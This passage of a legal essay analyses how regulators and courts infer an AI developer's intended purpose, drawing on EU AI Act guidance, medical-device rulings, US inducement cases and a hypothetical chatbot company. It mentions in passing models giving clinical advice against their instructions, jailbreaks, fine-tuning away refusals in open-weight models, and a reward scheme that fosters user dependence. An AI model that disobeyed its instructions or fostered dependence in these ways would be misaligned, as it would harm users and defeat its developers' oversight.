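The AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to ensure that someone tests and documents a system before it harms anyone. If an authority reads Larkfield's purpose too narrowly, employers may reject people on the advice of a tool that nobody has checked for that use, whereas too broad a reading leads to some unnecessary testing. Larkfield can also easily remove the doubt by describing its product more clearly, so it is reasonable to resolve ambiguity against the company.

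Mistakes have different consequences in an inducement case, where a court that reads too much into a slogan makes a company pay for wrongs committed by strangers. Other companies may then stop selling useful products or describing them truthfully. The justices in *Hikma* had this concern in mind when they refused to make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. Courts therefore interpret ambiguous statements in the seller's favour.

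The same distinction explains why the Commission and patent law treat silence differently. The Commission expects a provider to explain what its system is for, so a provider that says nothing about high-risk uses has given an incomplete explanation. Hikma had no comparable duty under patent law to steer doctors away from the patented use, so its silence was weak evidence that it encouraged that use.

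The distinction is imperfect, because authorities can fine providers that ignore the high-risk rules. A company that honestly thought its slogan was too vague to include recruitment could fairly ask for leniency at that stage. Because the purposes differ, a classification under the AI Act should also carry little weight in an American lawsuit. An authority could decide that recruitment was part of Larkfield's intended purpose without finding that anyone there wanted recruiters as customers, let alone that the company encouraged them to discriminate.

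### Devices that are not medical because the maker says so

Courts have worked on these questions for longer in medical-device law, where a maker's stated purpose can decide whether a product needs certification. In the 2012 *Brain Products* case, described in Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the CJEU gave considerable weight to a maker's exclusion of medical use. BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition. BioSemi stated on its website and in promotional material that the product was "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease".

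A competitor, Brain Products, had certified a similar device for clinical use. It argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too, because doctors could use it for diagnosis however BioSemi marketed it. The CJEU disagreed, holding that authorities cannot require a product to be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer has not conceived it for medical purposes. The judges noted that the directive repeatedly refers to patients, whereas BioSemi expected researchers to use ActiveTwo on healthy volunteers.

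BioSemi's exclusion was believable because it matched the company's market. The court did not address a maker that prints the same words on its product and then sells it to a hospital for diagnosis. Its Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, thought that a product that by its nature can only serve a medical purpose is a medical device even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one. According to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*, he also thought that classification could not rest on objective factors alone.

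That limit would apply to a maker who sold a pacemaker as an ornament, but a general-purpose chatbot has many uses outside medicine. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), usually called *Snitem*, relied on a statement by EU lawmakers that general-purpose software does not become a medical device when people use it in healthcare, because its manufacturer has to intend a specifically medical purpose.

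Advertising a product as general-purpose therefore has opposite effects in these two parts of EU law. Under the draft AI guidelines, Larkfield's broad advertising could make its chatbot a high-risk recruitment system. Under *Snitem*, the same advertising would help keep the chatbot outside medical-device law, even if thousands of people ask it about doses. The AI Act does not close this gap, because its high-risk rules cover medical AI mainly when the product is already a medical device that needs outside assessment.

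*Snitem* also shows how a developer can lose that protection for part of a product. The case concerned software that compared a patient's data with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of excessive doses or dangerous combinations. The judges held that this function was a medical device, although functions that only stored or transmitted records were not. If Larkfield added a "medicine checker" to its chatbot, that feature could need certification even if the rest of the chatbot did not.

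### What a maker's words cannot do

In *Diagramm Halbach*, decided on 2 July 2026, the CJEU considered the reverse of BioSemi's situation, because the promotional material made the product sound more medical than it was. A German distributor sold blank plastic wristbands on which hospitals could print patients' details. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the manufacturer's promotional document discussed medication errors and explained that good wristbands help staff give the right drug to the right patient. A German trade association argued that the wristbands were medical devices and that the distributor should have checked their certification.

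The court held that a statement matters only if it comes from the manufacturer, appears in one of the sources the law lists (such as a label, instructions or promotional material), and relates to how people are meant to use the product. Background information that merely helps sell the product is not decisive. The facts about medication errors explained why hospitals might want wristbands, but the only use the document described was identifying patients.

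The judges added that a manufacturer's words alone cannot make a product a medical device. The product must also be objectively capable of a medical function, and a blank wristband is not, because it does no more than a name badge. Osborne Clarke concludes that a manufacturer also cannot remove a real medical device from the rules by deleting medical language from its brochure.

For a general-purpose model, the capability condition excludes very little. Larkfield's chatbot can suggest a diagnosis or a dose, which is much closer to a medical function than anything a wristband does. The dispute would depend mostly on what Larkfield had said, and the CJEU interprets a manufacturer's statements as their recipients would understand them. A slogan that patients would understand as an offer of medical advice could therefore count against Larkfield in Europe, even if its writers meant something vaguer.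 In an American inducement case, the patients' understanding alone would not be enough to establish liability.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* advises companies to assess each feature of an AI product separately. A tool that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter may be administrative, while one that ranks possible diagnoses or suggests dosing is more likely to be a medical device. Sidley also recommends repeating the assessment whenever features or marketing change, which for a chatbot could be every few weeks.

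### The FDA and a wristband that estimated blood pressure

The FDA has more freedom to consider evidence beyond a company's statements. Under its objective-intent rule, 21 CFR 801.4, officials can treat a disclaimer as only one of the seller's statements and weigh it against the product's design and how the seller distributes it.

WHOOP, a company that sells fitness wristbands, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP said the feature was for wellness and was not meant to diagnose or treat anything. The FDA nevertheless concluded in its warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), that the feature was a medical device and that WHOOP was selling it without authorization.

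The agency based its argument mainly on what the feature did. It reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and it had already treated other blood pressure monitors as medical devices even when their labels did not mention diagnosis. The feature's design supported this conclusion because each reading appeared on a green, yellow and orange gauge that indicated a target range. WHOOP's own statements also supported it. The company advertised "medical-grade health & performance insights" and told users that higher blood pressure might be a sign of poor sleep.

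The FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers but found that they did not outweigh the design. It added that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, and took this as proof that the disclaimers did not work. Such use is good evidence of how customers understood the feature but weaker evidence of what WHOOP wanted, because customers can ignore a sincere warning.

WHOOP kept the feature running while it argued with the agency, and the dispute ended in its favour. In January 2026, the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints a June 2026 letter telling WHOOP that the agency did not intend to enforce the medical-device requirements, because of the new guidance and the changes WHOOP had made to the product and its labelling. The letter applies only to the modified feature and does not withdraw the agency's earlier reasoning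 about disclaimers. Because the product and the guidance changed along with the labelling, the outcome does not show how much the new labelling achieved by itself.

BioSemi and WHOOP both sold products that measured the body, and both denied a medical purpose. BioSemi's denial was consistent with its sales to researchers, but WHOOP's conflicted with a coloured gauge that showed ordinary customers whether their blood pressure was on target. Larkfield's general chatbot is closer to BioSemi's product, because answering questions is not inherently medical. A Larkfield feature that took a user's weight and symptoms and returned a dose would be closer to WHOOP's, and a small-print disclaimer saying "not medical advice" would do little to change that.

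### How much each kind of statement proves

A developer's statement can have one effect in law and another as evidence of what the developer actually wanted. The table compares these effects, using recruitment as the example. The *Hikma* column assumes, for comparison, that screening applicants with the chatbot is unlawful.

| What Larkfield publishes | AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Encouragement under *Hikma* | Evidence of what Larkfield wanted |
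|---|---|---|---|
| "One assistant for every task at work" | Recruitment included, unless consistently excluded | No | Very weak |
| A video of the chatbot ranking CVs | Recruitment included | Probably | Strong |
| A user guide with a ready-made prompt for ranking applicants | Recruitment included | Probably | Strong |
| A ban in the terms of service only | Not enough if other materials promote the use | Some evidence against it | Weak evidence against the purpose |
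| A clear limit in all materials | Recruitment probably excluded | Good evidence against it | Moderate evidence against the purpose |

Marketing is most informative about intended use when it is specific. Nearly every AI company claims that its product is versatile, so the claim barely distinguishes companies that want recruiters as customers from those that have never thought about them. A video about ranking CVs is better evidence that a company wants recruiters as customers, because the company had to choose that example over hundreds of others and pay to produce the video.

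Instructions can reveal as much about intended use as advertisements, since a company seldom explains in detail how to do something it hopes customers will avoid. Warnings are harder to interpret. If Larkfield's user guide tells people to check any dose with a pharmacist, the company evidently expects questions about doses, but the warning does not show that it wants them. The Court in *Hikma* took a similar view of the leaflet for heart patients, observing that otherwise even a warning against a patented use could count as encouraging it. Treating warnings as admissions would also discourage developers from writing them.

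A standard disclaimer is weak evidence that a developer doesn't want the business it forbids. A lawyer can add one to the terms of service in a few minutes, and a company that secretly wants the business has almost as much reason to add it as one that doesn't. Suppose an investigator sees a 20% chance that a developer wants recruiters as customers. Suppose also that 90% of developers without that aim forbid applicant screening in their terms, and that 70% of developers with the aim do the same on legal advice. Finding the clause lowers the probability only to about 16%. If the clause is missing, the probability rises to about 43%, because few developers that don't want the business would leave out such an easy precaution.

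An exclusion is better evidence when the developer loses business by sticking to it. Suppose Larkfield's home page tells recruiters to buy a different product, and its sales staff turn down a large contract from a staffing agency. If 40% of developers without the aim would go that far, but only 2% of those with it, the investigator's estimate of the chance that Larkfield has the aim falls from 20% to about 1%. BioSemi's statement was this kind of evidence to some extent, because telling the public that its device is not for diagnosis makes the device harder to sell to hospitals.

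Even an exclusion that takes little effort to write can be useful for reasons other than proving intent. It warns customers that the developer has not prepared the product for the excluded use, and it gives the developer a contractual ground for cutting off customers who ignore it. Under the AI Act, it can also help make a staffing agency responsible for a recruitment tool that the agency builds. A court can accept all of these effects without believing that the developer meant what it wrote.

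## What do design choices and safeguards show?

A developer can change its advertising quickly, but building a product takes months of decisions, many of which cost money. Design can therefore be better evidence of intended use than anything the developer says. A court must first decide whether to examine the model, the product built on it, or a single feature. Larkfield's model can draw almost anything, and the chatbot built on it has many lawful uses, but a button in that chatbot labelled "remove clothing" would have very few.

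The smaller the part of a product under examination, the easier it is to tell what it is for. Claimants therefore tend to challenge a specific part, while developers defend the product as a whole.

### A toolkit and the scripts inside it

NVIDIA makes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that companies use to build and train language models. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors' AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reported that three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, had brought a proposed class action against NVIDIA in a federal court in California. They alleged that NVIDIA had trained its own models on pirated copies of their books. They also alleged that it had helped its customers infringe copyright by giving them scripts that downloaded and prepared The Pile, a large collection of text for training AI that included a dataset of about 196,640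 books.

The Supreme Court decided *Cox* while NVIDIA's motion to dismiss was pending, and both sides filed briefs about the decision on 3 April 2026. NVIDIA (2026) asked the judge to consider the whole toolkit, which customers could also use to train models on licensed or public-domain text, recognize speech or analyse biological molecules. It said that the download function was optional, that customers had to modify the script before it would download anything, and that the authors had not identified a single customer who used the function to obtain The Pile. NVIDIA also argued that inducement depends on what a provider says and does to encourage infringement, not on what its product can do or even what the provider designed it to do.

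*Plaintiffs' Supplemental Brief Regarding Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (Nath and colleagues, 2026) replies to NVIDIA that the plaintiffs are challenging the scripts, not the toolkit, and that nobody could run the scripts without copying the books. According to the complaint, NVIDIA worried that the download would take its customers too long, so it wrote code to fetch and extract 30 files in about 70 minutes. NVIDIA had compared its toolkit to Microsoft Word, which opens a document whether or not somebody pirated the text. The plaintiffs answered that this comparison would hold only if Word had a function for downloading pirated text straight into the document.

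On 5 May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim proceed. Considering the scripts by themselves, he wrote that, as alleged, they had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement", according to TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026). He contrasted them with Sony's video recorder and Cox's internet service. That was enough for the tailored-service route to liability, and he also accepted the inducement route. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that he treated advertising as only one example of an act of encouragement, so writing and distributing the code could be another. To show knowledge, the plaintiffs alleged that NVIDIA had trained several of its own models on The Pile before giving customers the means to get it.

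Tigar was ruling only on allegations. Frankfurt Kurnit emphasizes that the authors still have to prove that NVIDIA designed the scripts with infringement in mind, and that The Pile contained their books. Tigar dismissed their vicarious infringement claim but allowed them to revise it. Their allegations showed that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from obtaining pirated books or that access to The Pile attracted customers.

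The authors filed an amended complaint in November 2026. It accuses NVIDIA of uploading pirated books to strangers and sharing them with business partners, including Adobe, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026). No court has yet tested these claims either. On 26 August 2027, Tigar will consider whether the case can continue as a class action, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports.

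The authors may find it hard to prove that the scripts have no other purpose. The Pile contains much more than the pirated books, and NVIDIA says it trained one of the disputed models only on other parts of the collection. If customers could lawfully do the same, the scripts have a lawful use.

The scripts are strong evidence that NVIDIA meant its customers to obtain The Pile, because the purpose of a downloader for a particular dataset is to help people get that dataset. They are weaker evidence that NVIDIA wanted anyone to infringe copyright, because a company that believed the copying was lawful, or that thought of The Pile only as a popular research dataset, would have written the same code.

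### How finely a claimant can divide a product

Tigar's approach needs a limit. If claimants could define the object however they liked, they could identify some part of every versatile product as having no lawful use, and the Betamax rule would protect nobody. A film studio, for example, could sue Larkfield over "the feature that draws our character", which infringes almost every time somebody uses it.

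A sensible limit would be to ask whether the developer made the part separately, for instance by writing it as its own program or giving it a name or an on/off setting. NVIDIA's scripts pass this test because somebody wrote them to do one job. The ability to draw a particular character fails it because the model acquired that ability in training along with thousands of others, and no engineer could extract it and supply it to a customer separately. Tigar did not state such a test, but his decision is consistent with it, as is *Snitem*, in which the CJEU classified medical software function by function.

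### Pipes, scales and razor blades

Courts had to classify dual-use objects long before AI. Selling drug paraphernalia is a federal crime in the United States, and the U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia* section defines it as equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The section names 15 kinds of object, including bongs and cocaine freebase kits. For anything else, a court may consider eight factors along with any other logically relevant evidence. Four concern how the seller presents the item: its instructions, accompanying descriptive material, advertising and shop display. The others are whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of such goods, how much of the seller's business the item represents, what lawful uses the item has in the community, and expert testimony.

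In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court considered whose intention matters under the federal definition of drug paraphernalia. Lana Acty's company ran a shop in Iowa. Officers seized bongs, pipes, scales, powders for diluting drugs, and advertisements for "Coke Kits". Acty argued that "primarily intended" meant intended by the seller, so prosecutors had to prove that she personally intended the items to be used with drugs.

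The Court disagreed and interpreted both parts of the definition objectively. An object is "designed for use" with drugs if its features make any other use contrived, such as keeping flowers in a bong. "Primarily intended" refers to what customers in general are likely to do with the object. Ordinary goods such as scales and razor blades can become paraphernalia because of how a particular shop displays and sells them.

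Prosecutors must also prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs, but they don't have to prove that this was the seller's purpose or that the seller knew what any particular customer would do. The justices reasoned that a shopkeeper wants to make a sale and is indifferent to what happens next, so a purpose requirement would let people sell freebase kits by proving that indifference.

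This is a much lower standard than the one in *Cox*, where knowing that customers would infringe was not enough. The difference is easier to accept because the definition of paraphernalia excludes most ordinary goods, so a low standard for the seller's state of mind affects few honest businesses. By contrast, if knowledge alone were enough for contributory infringement, every company that provides internet access would be at risk of liability.

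Justice Scalia, joined by two colleagues, agreed with the result but thought a seller's intention could also turn an ordinary object into paraphernalia. His example was a shopkeeper who sells a drinking straw and explains how to take drugs with it. The majority rejected a related example about paper clips, because one customer's plans do not change how customers generally use them.

Larkfield's chatbot is closer to the scales than to the bong. By analogy with the majority's reasoning, if one salesperson showed one customer how to make sexual images of an actor, that would not change what the chatbot is for. It might still make Larkfield liable for that customer's images. A gallery of suggested prompts on the chatbot's opening screen would be different because every user sees it. If it paired photographs of actors with the prompt "show me more", it would count against Larkfield in the same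 way as the shop's display.

### Tools for breaking digital locks

American copyright law also bans tools for getting round digital locks, such as the encryption on a film disc. Under section 1201 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a tool is illegal if its maker primarily designed or produced it to get round such locks, if it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that, or if the seller knowingly markets it for that purpose. Lawful uses therefore protect a maker less than they do under the Betamax rule, because a tool with many lawful uses is still illegal if its maker designed it mainly to break locks.

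Congress also settled which object to examine under this statute, because the ban covers any "component, or part thereof". If Larkfield added a button that stripped the copy protection from e-books, a court could consider the button separately from the rest of the chatbot. The chatbot's general ability to write code would probably not violate the ban, even though some of that code could break copy protection, because Larkfield did not design or market the ability for that purpose and programmers use it mostly for other things.

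The same section does not require makers of electronic, telecommunications and computing products to design them to respond to any particular protective measure, as long as the products are not otherwise banned. Section 1201 also leaves contributory liability unchanged, so a claimant cannot simply apply its three tests in a case like *Nazemian*.

### From an ability to a button

An innocent developer could explain some facts about an AI product's design much more easily than others. Suppose an investigator starts by assigning a 5% chance that a company like Larkfield wants customers who make sexual images of real people without their consent. The invented figures in this table illustrate how the evidence might rank.

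| What the investigator finds | Companies that want these customers | Companies that don't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of purpose, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can produce such an image | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 5% |
| It does so on a plain request | 90% | 30% | 3 | 14% |
| It lacks a filter that most competitors have | 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| The company removed its filter after warnings and did not replace it | 30% | 1% | 30 | 61% |
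| The company built a button for undressing people in photographs | 25% | 0.05% | 500 | 96% |

An investigator should not multiply these ratios together, because the facts overlap. A chatbot without a filter is more likely to make the image on a plain request.

A model's default behaviour, meaning how it responds when users don't try to trick it, is better evidence of intended use than its abilities, because developers train their models to accept some requests and refuse others. But developers do not fully control the result. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that, in a range of scenarios, GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave the kind of clinical advice that the FDA regulates as a medical device, even when told not to. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models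 disobey such instructions. But it shows that a chatbot can give device-like advice against its developer's instructions, so such advice is poor evidence that the developer wanted it.

How much a missing safeguard proves depends on what the developer had been told and what similar companies do. In *Grokster*, the missing filter could not have established liability by itself. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, decided six days after *Cox*, a photographer said the company had ignored more than 100 notices he sent about particular images. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the judge let his claims continue and distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Other judges may not follow this reasoning, since the Supreme Court in *Cox* required either active encouragement or a tailored service, and ignoring notices is neither. Still, ignoring 100 specific complaints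 is stronger evidence of what a company wanted than never having built a filter.

Removing a safeguard is even more revealing, because the company evidently knew how to build the filter, could afford to run it, and had been warned what would happen without it. It may still have had an innocent reason. Switching the filter off in March would look like a repair if it had been rejecting every photograph of a person on a beach, customers had complained, and Larkfield's engineers released a more accurate one in April. But if they switched it off only for customers on the most expensive plan and never replaced it, an investigator could reasonably conclude that Larkfield was selling access to the images.

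A dedicated mode or button is the hardest design choice to explain innocently, because somebody had to propose it, name it, place it on the screen and test it. But it proves only the purpose that its function reveals. A mode called "adult" is strong evidence that a developer wants people to make sexual images, but many such images show invented people. To prove that the developer wanted sexual images of real people made without their consent, an investigator would need something more specific, such as a prompt in that mode to upload a photograph of somebody else.

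### A chatbot that declines to advise voters

A working safeguard can also be evidence of what a developer did not intend. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat safeguards this way for elections. The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends people to use it to influence an election or how individuals vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that, according to the Commission, the provider must specifically aim to affect whether or how people vote, and a system is not high-risk merely because it can have this effect.

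The Commission would not classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards against being used to influence how people vote. One example is a chatbot that clearly replies that it cannot give voting advice. Another is a system that provides only neutral information, such as how to register, when to vote and where to find the parties' official websites. By contrast, an app that asks people for their political views and names the closest party would be high-risk.

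A refusal is better evidence than a disclaimer in the terms of service, because it disappoints users and limits what they can do. An official can also test it from an ordinary account, without asking the developer for documents. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot refuses to answer "Who should I vote for?" but tells a user which party best matches her views on tax and housing. The refusal would prove little, because the chatbot still works as a voter advice app when the user rephrases the question. If the chatbot instead refused 190 of 200 differently worded requests, the ten failures would look like ordinary errors in a real safeguard.

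The draft is less clear about chatbots without such a safeguard. The European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as allowing these chatbots to count as voter advice tools. It welcomes this but complains that the point is hard to find among the Commission's examples. It wants the final guidelines to state explicitly when general-purpose chatbots are covered and which safeguards would be enough to exclude them.

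This reading does not follow from the examples alone. Even if good safeguards are enough to show that a chatbot is not meant for influencing votes, a chatbot without them is not necessarily meant for it, since the developer may never have thought about elections. The reading does fit the Commission's general approach, which requires a provider of a broadly advertised system to exclude high-risk uses consistently. But the Commission would then be counting a use as "intended" when the developer merely failed to prevent it, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that being capable of influence is not enough.

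### The European ban on sexual deepfakes

In 2026, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act to directly address the missing safeguard against sexual images of real people. The amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) described the ban as a direct result of the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

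The first prohibition concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's freely given consent (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The second concerns child sexual abuse material. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an independent guide to the Act, these are Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb), and they also cover systems that were already on the market when the ban took effect.

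A provider can break the EU's ban on "nudification" apps in two ways, only one of which depends on purpose. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reported that the provisional deal reached in May would ban systems placed on the market either "with the purpose of creating such content" or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The adopted version keeps the second condition. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, a system is banned if it lacks "reasonable and adequate safety measures" to reliably prevent such images, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the images.

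Larkfield would therefore be in serious legal trouble in Europe. Its chatbot makes a sexual image of a classmate for anyone who asks, and a ban in its terms of service is hardly an adequate safety measure. An authority would not have to show that anyone at Larkfield wanted or promoted the images. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the same independent guide's page on *Chapter II*.

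That page also describes the practices in Article 5 as prohibited "whatever safeguards are applied". A general-purpose image generator needs adequate safeguards to be lawful, so this description cannot be right for such a product, though it may be true of an app whose whole purpose is undressing people. For general-purpose developers, the ban works more like a safety standard. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* quoted Sadia Berdaï, who works on AI and innovation, as saying that the ban "is not a strict prohibition". It also reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban when the European Parliament voted.

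Lawmakers had good reason not to rely on purpose alone. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can nearly always say it intended a harmless use, such as making birthday cards, and it makes no difference to a victim whether the developer welcomed the image or just failed to stop it. But a fine for poor filters, like a high-risk classification, would be weak evidence of intention in an American lawsuit. The claimant could still use the underlying facts, such as complaints that Larkfield ignored.

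### Cost, research and openness

Developers often have reasons for weak safeguards other than wanting misuse. A filter costs money to build and run, and it also blocks some harmless requests, which can be the bigger drawback. Suppose Larkfield's customers request 10 million images a day, of which 2,000 are sexual images of real people. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would stop 1,900 harmful images and about 100,000 harmless ones. A company could honestly decide that this filter was not good enough. Larkfield would find it much harder to justify rejecting a filter that caught as many harmful images but wrongly blocked only 0.01% of the rest, or about 1,000 a day.

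An investigator can also check whether a company applies its explanation consistently. If Larkfield says it can't afford to screen photographs but pays for a system that stops users from generating Larkfield's logo, cost is probably not the real reason. Cox's critics made a similar comparison when they noted how readily it disconnected customers who did not pay.

Research is a convincing explanation when the developer's conduct fits it. Scientists who study how models learn to refuse requests may need a version that refuses nothing. They would normally share it with a limited group and explain what they were testing. A public app with a monthly subscription and no refusals does not look like research, even if the developer calls it that in the terms of service.

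Openness is the hardest explanation to assess. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with modest skill can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests and run it without the original filters. An unrestricted copy online is therefore poor evidence of what the original developer wanted. The developer's choices before publication are better evidence, such as whether it trained the model to refuse sexual images of real people, tested how easily others could undo that training, and supplied a filter with the weights. If it did none of these things but published a guide to switching off the refusals, the guide would count heavily against it.

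While EU institutions were negotiating the deepfake ban, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. The organization argued that a provider should not be liable for other people's misuse if it takes appropriate security and corrective measures and its system does not "explicitly facilitate" the banned images. It would apply the same protection when someone bypasses the safeguards with a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

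This is a reasonable way to separate careful developers from those that invite misuse, but the duty to correct reported misuse is hard to apply to open-weight models. Larkfield can update a chatbot on its own servers within hours of a complaint, but it cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An authority might accept that Larkfield did what was reasonable by withdrawing the download and improving the next version. Or it might say that Larkfield should have taken more care before publication, knowing it could never repair those copies. That would be a fair criticism of Larkfield's precautions, but it would not be evidence that Larkfield wanted the images, because a developer that publishes its weights loses control over harmless and harmful uses alike.

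## What do training data, fine-tuning and system prompts show?

Developers make a chatbot in stages. They first train a model on an enormous collection of text or images (pretraining), then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. They usually also score its answers and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Finally, they write the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. Developers exercise much more choice at some stages than at others. For example, someone at Larkfield wrote every word of its system prompt, but nobody there has read all the billions of pages in its pretraining data.

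### A web crawl and a chosen dataset

Much pretraining data comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. A large crawl contains recipes, court judgments, pornography and advice on making poisons, because the web does. Suppose Larkfield's crawl holds three billion pages, and an investigator finds 50,000 about choosing between job applicants. Those pages help explain why the chatbot can rank applicants, but they are almost no evidence of whether Larkfield wanted it to, since any other developer's crawl would contain much the same pages.

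The developer's changes to the crawl are more informative. Developers filter out pages they consider useless or harmful, and they repeat some sources so that the model learns more from them. If Larkfield trained on the 50,000 recruitment pages twenty times over, somebody must have selected them. If it filtered out sexual images in general but kept a collection of leaked photographs of actors, that exception would be much stronger evidence of intended use than the lack of any filter.

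A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, so a developer can choose each one, or at least set the rule for collecting them. Suppose Larkfield fine-tunes its model on 5,000 job applications, each with a recruiter's score. Few companies would pay for such a dataset unless they wanted a model to score applicants, although a researcher might use it to study bias in hiring.

Such data are usually better evidence of the intended task than of any harm that results. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a chatbot that assesses people for car insurance using a company's past decisions. The data show the company's aim, but the chatbot may also copy an old bias against some groups of customers that the company never noticed. In another example, a fine-tuned model falsely accuses a law professor of a crime because its dataset happened to include several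 news reports of similar accusations at the same organization. As with NVIDIA's dataset scripts, the choice of data shows that somebody wanted to use them, but the unlawful result needs separate proof.

Sometimes the data do supply that proof. Suppose Larkfield's chatbot marks down older applicants, and an investigator initially puts the chance that the company deliberately trained it to do so at 1%. If 95% of models trained for that purpose would behave this way, as would 20% of other models because of biases in their data, the behaviour raises the probability to about 5%. Suppose the fine-tuning data also contain hundreds of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age, with the younger applicant always scored higher. If 60% of developers with that purpose would have such data, but only 0.1% of other developers would, this discovery alone raises the probability from 1%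 to about 86%. The investigator would still have to check how Larkfield used the pairs, because engineers also use applications that differ only in age to test models for age bias.

### What earns a high score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, people or another AI model score them, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well. The scoring criteria show what the developer was trying to achieve, though they often stand in for something harder to measure. For example, Larkfield may want accurate answers but reward the ones that users like, and end up with a chatbot that flatters people.

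Suppose Larkfield's scoring guide gives extra points when a user keeps talking after saying goodbye. That is strong evidence that the company wants long conversations. If a lonely teenager then becomes dependent on the chatbot, the guide makes it hard for Larkfield to claim that the dependence was unforeseeable, but does not prove that anyone there wanted it to happen.

Gaps in the training criteria are weaker evidence of the developer's purpose. Hacker and Holweg imagine a model that gives harmful or suicidal advice in a sensitive conversation because its trainers left out the psychological warning signs it needed to learn. A developer that forgot about distressed users would leave the same gap as one that did not care about them.

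Many developers also write a behaviour specification, a document describing how the model should respond and why. It is stronger evidence if the people scoring answers had to apply it, because it then helped to shape the model, than if Larkfield only published it as one more public statement. If the published specification requires the chatbot to decline to rank applicants, but the scoring guide gives full marks for a well-argued ranking, an investigator should rely on the guide, because Larkfield used it to train the model.

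### Instructions in plain words

Regulators and courts can read a system prompt directly, without statistical analysis. If Larkfield's prompt contains the sentence "When a user uploads several job applications, put them in order and explain your choice", somebody at the company wanted the chatbot to rank applicants. This is about as direct as evidence of intended use can be. It is better than an advertisement in one respect, because the writer was trying to make the product work and usually had no outside audience in mind. Some developers, including xAI, have published prompts for their chatbots, and a developer that expects to publish a prompt has more reason to word it for the public.

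A prohibition is harder to interpret. "Do not undress people in photographs" shows that Larkfield foresaw such requests, and is modest evidence that it did not want to satisfy them. An instruction not to refuse a request merely because it is sexual suggests that Larkfield wants adult content, which may be lawful. An instruction not to ask whether the person in a photograph has agreed would be much harder to reconcile with a lawful purpose.

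A developer can rewrite its system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so a copy from March may not show what the chatbot's instructions were in February. Users sometimes get a chatbot to recite its prompt, but chatbots can make things up, so the developer's own dated records are more reliable. A series of versions can reveal more than any one of them. Suppose Larkfield adds the ban on undressing people after a week of complaints, deletes it when use of the image tool falls, and restores it only after a newspaper writes about the pictures. That sequence would be nearly as strong evidence against Larkfield as switching off a filter.

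Deployers also write their own prompts. When a staffing agency connects its software to Larkfield's model and instructs the model to score applicants, the prompt is evidence of the agency's intended use. It is evidence of Larkfield's intended use only if Larkfield contributed to the prompt, for instance by giving the agency a template.

### Grok and the images of January 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is available inside X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could get it to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users needed only a picture and a few words.

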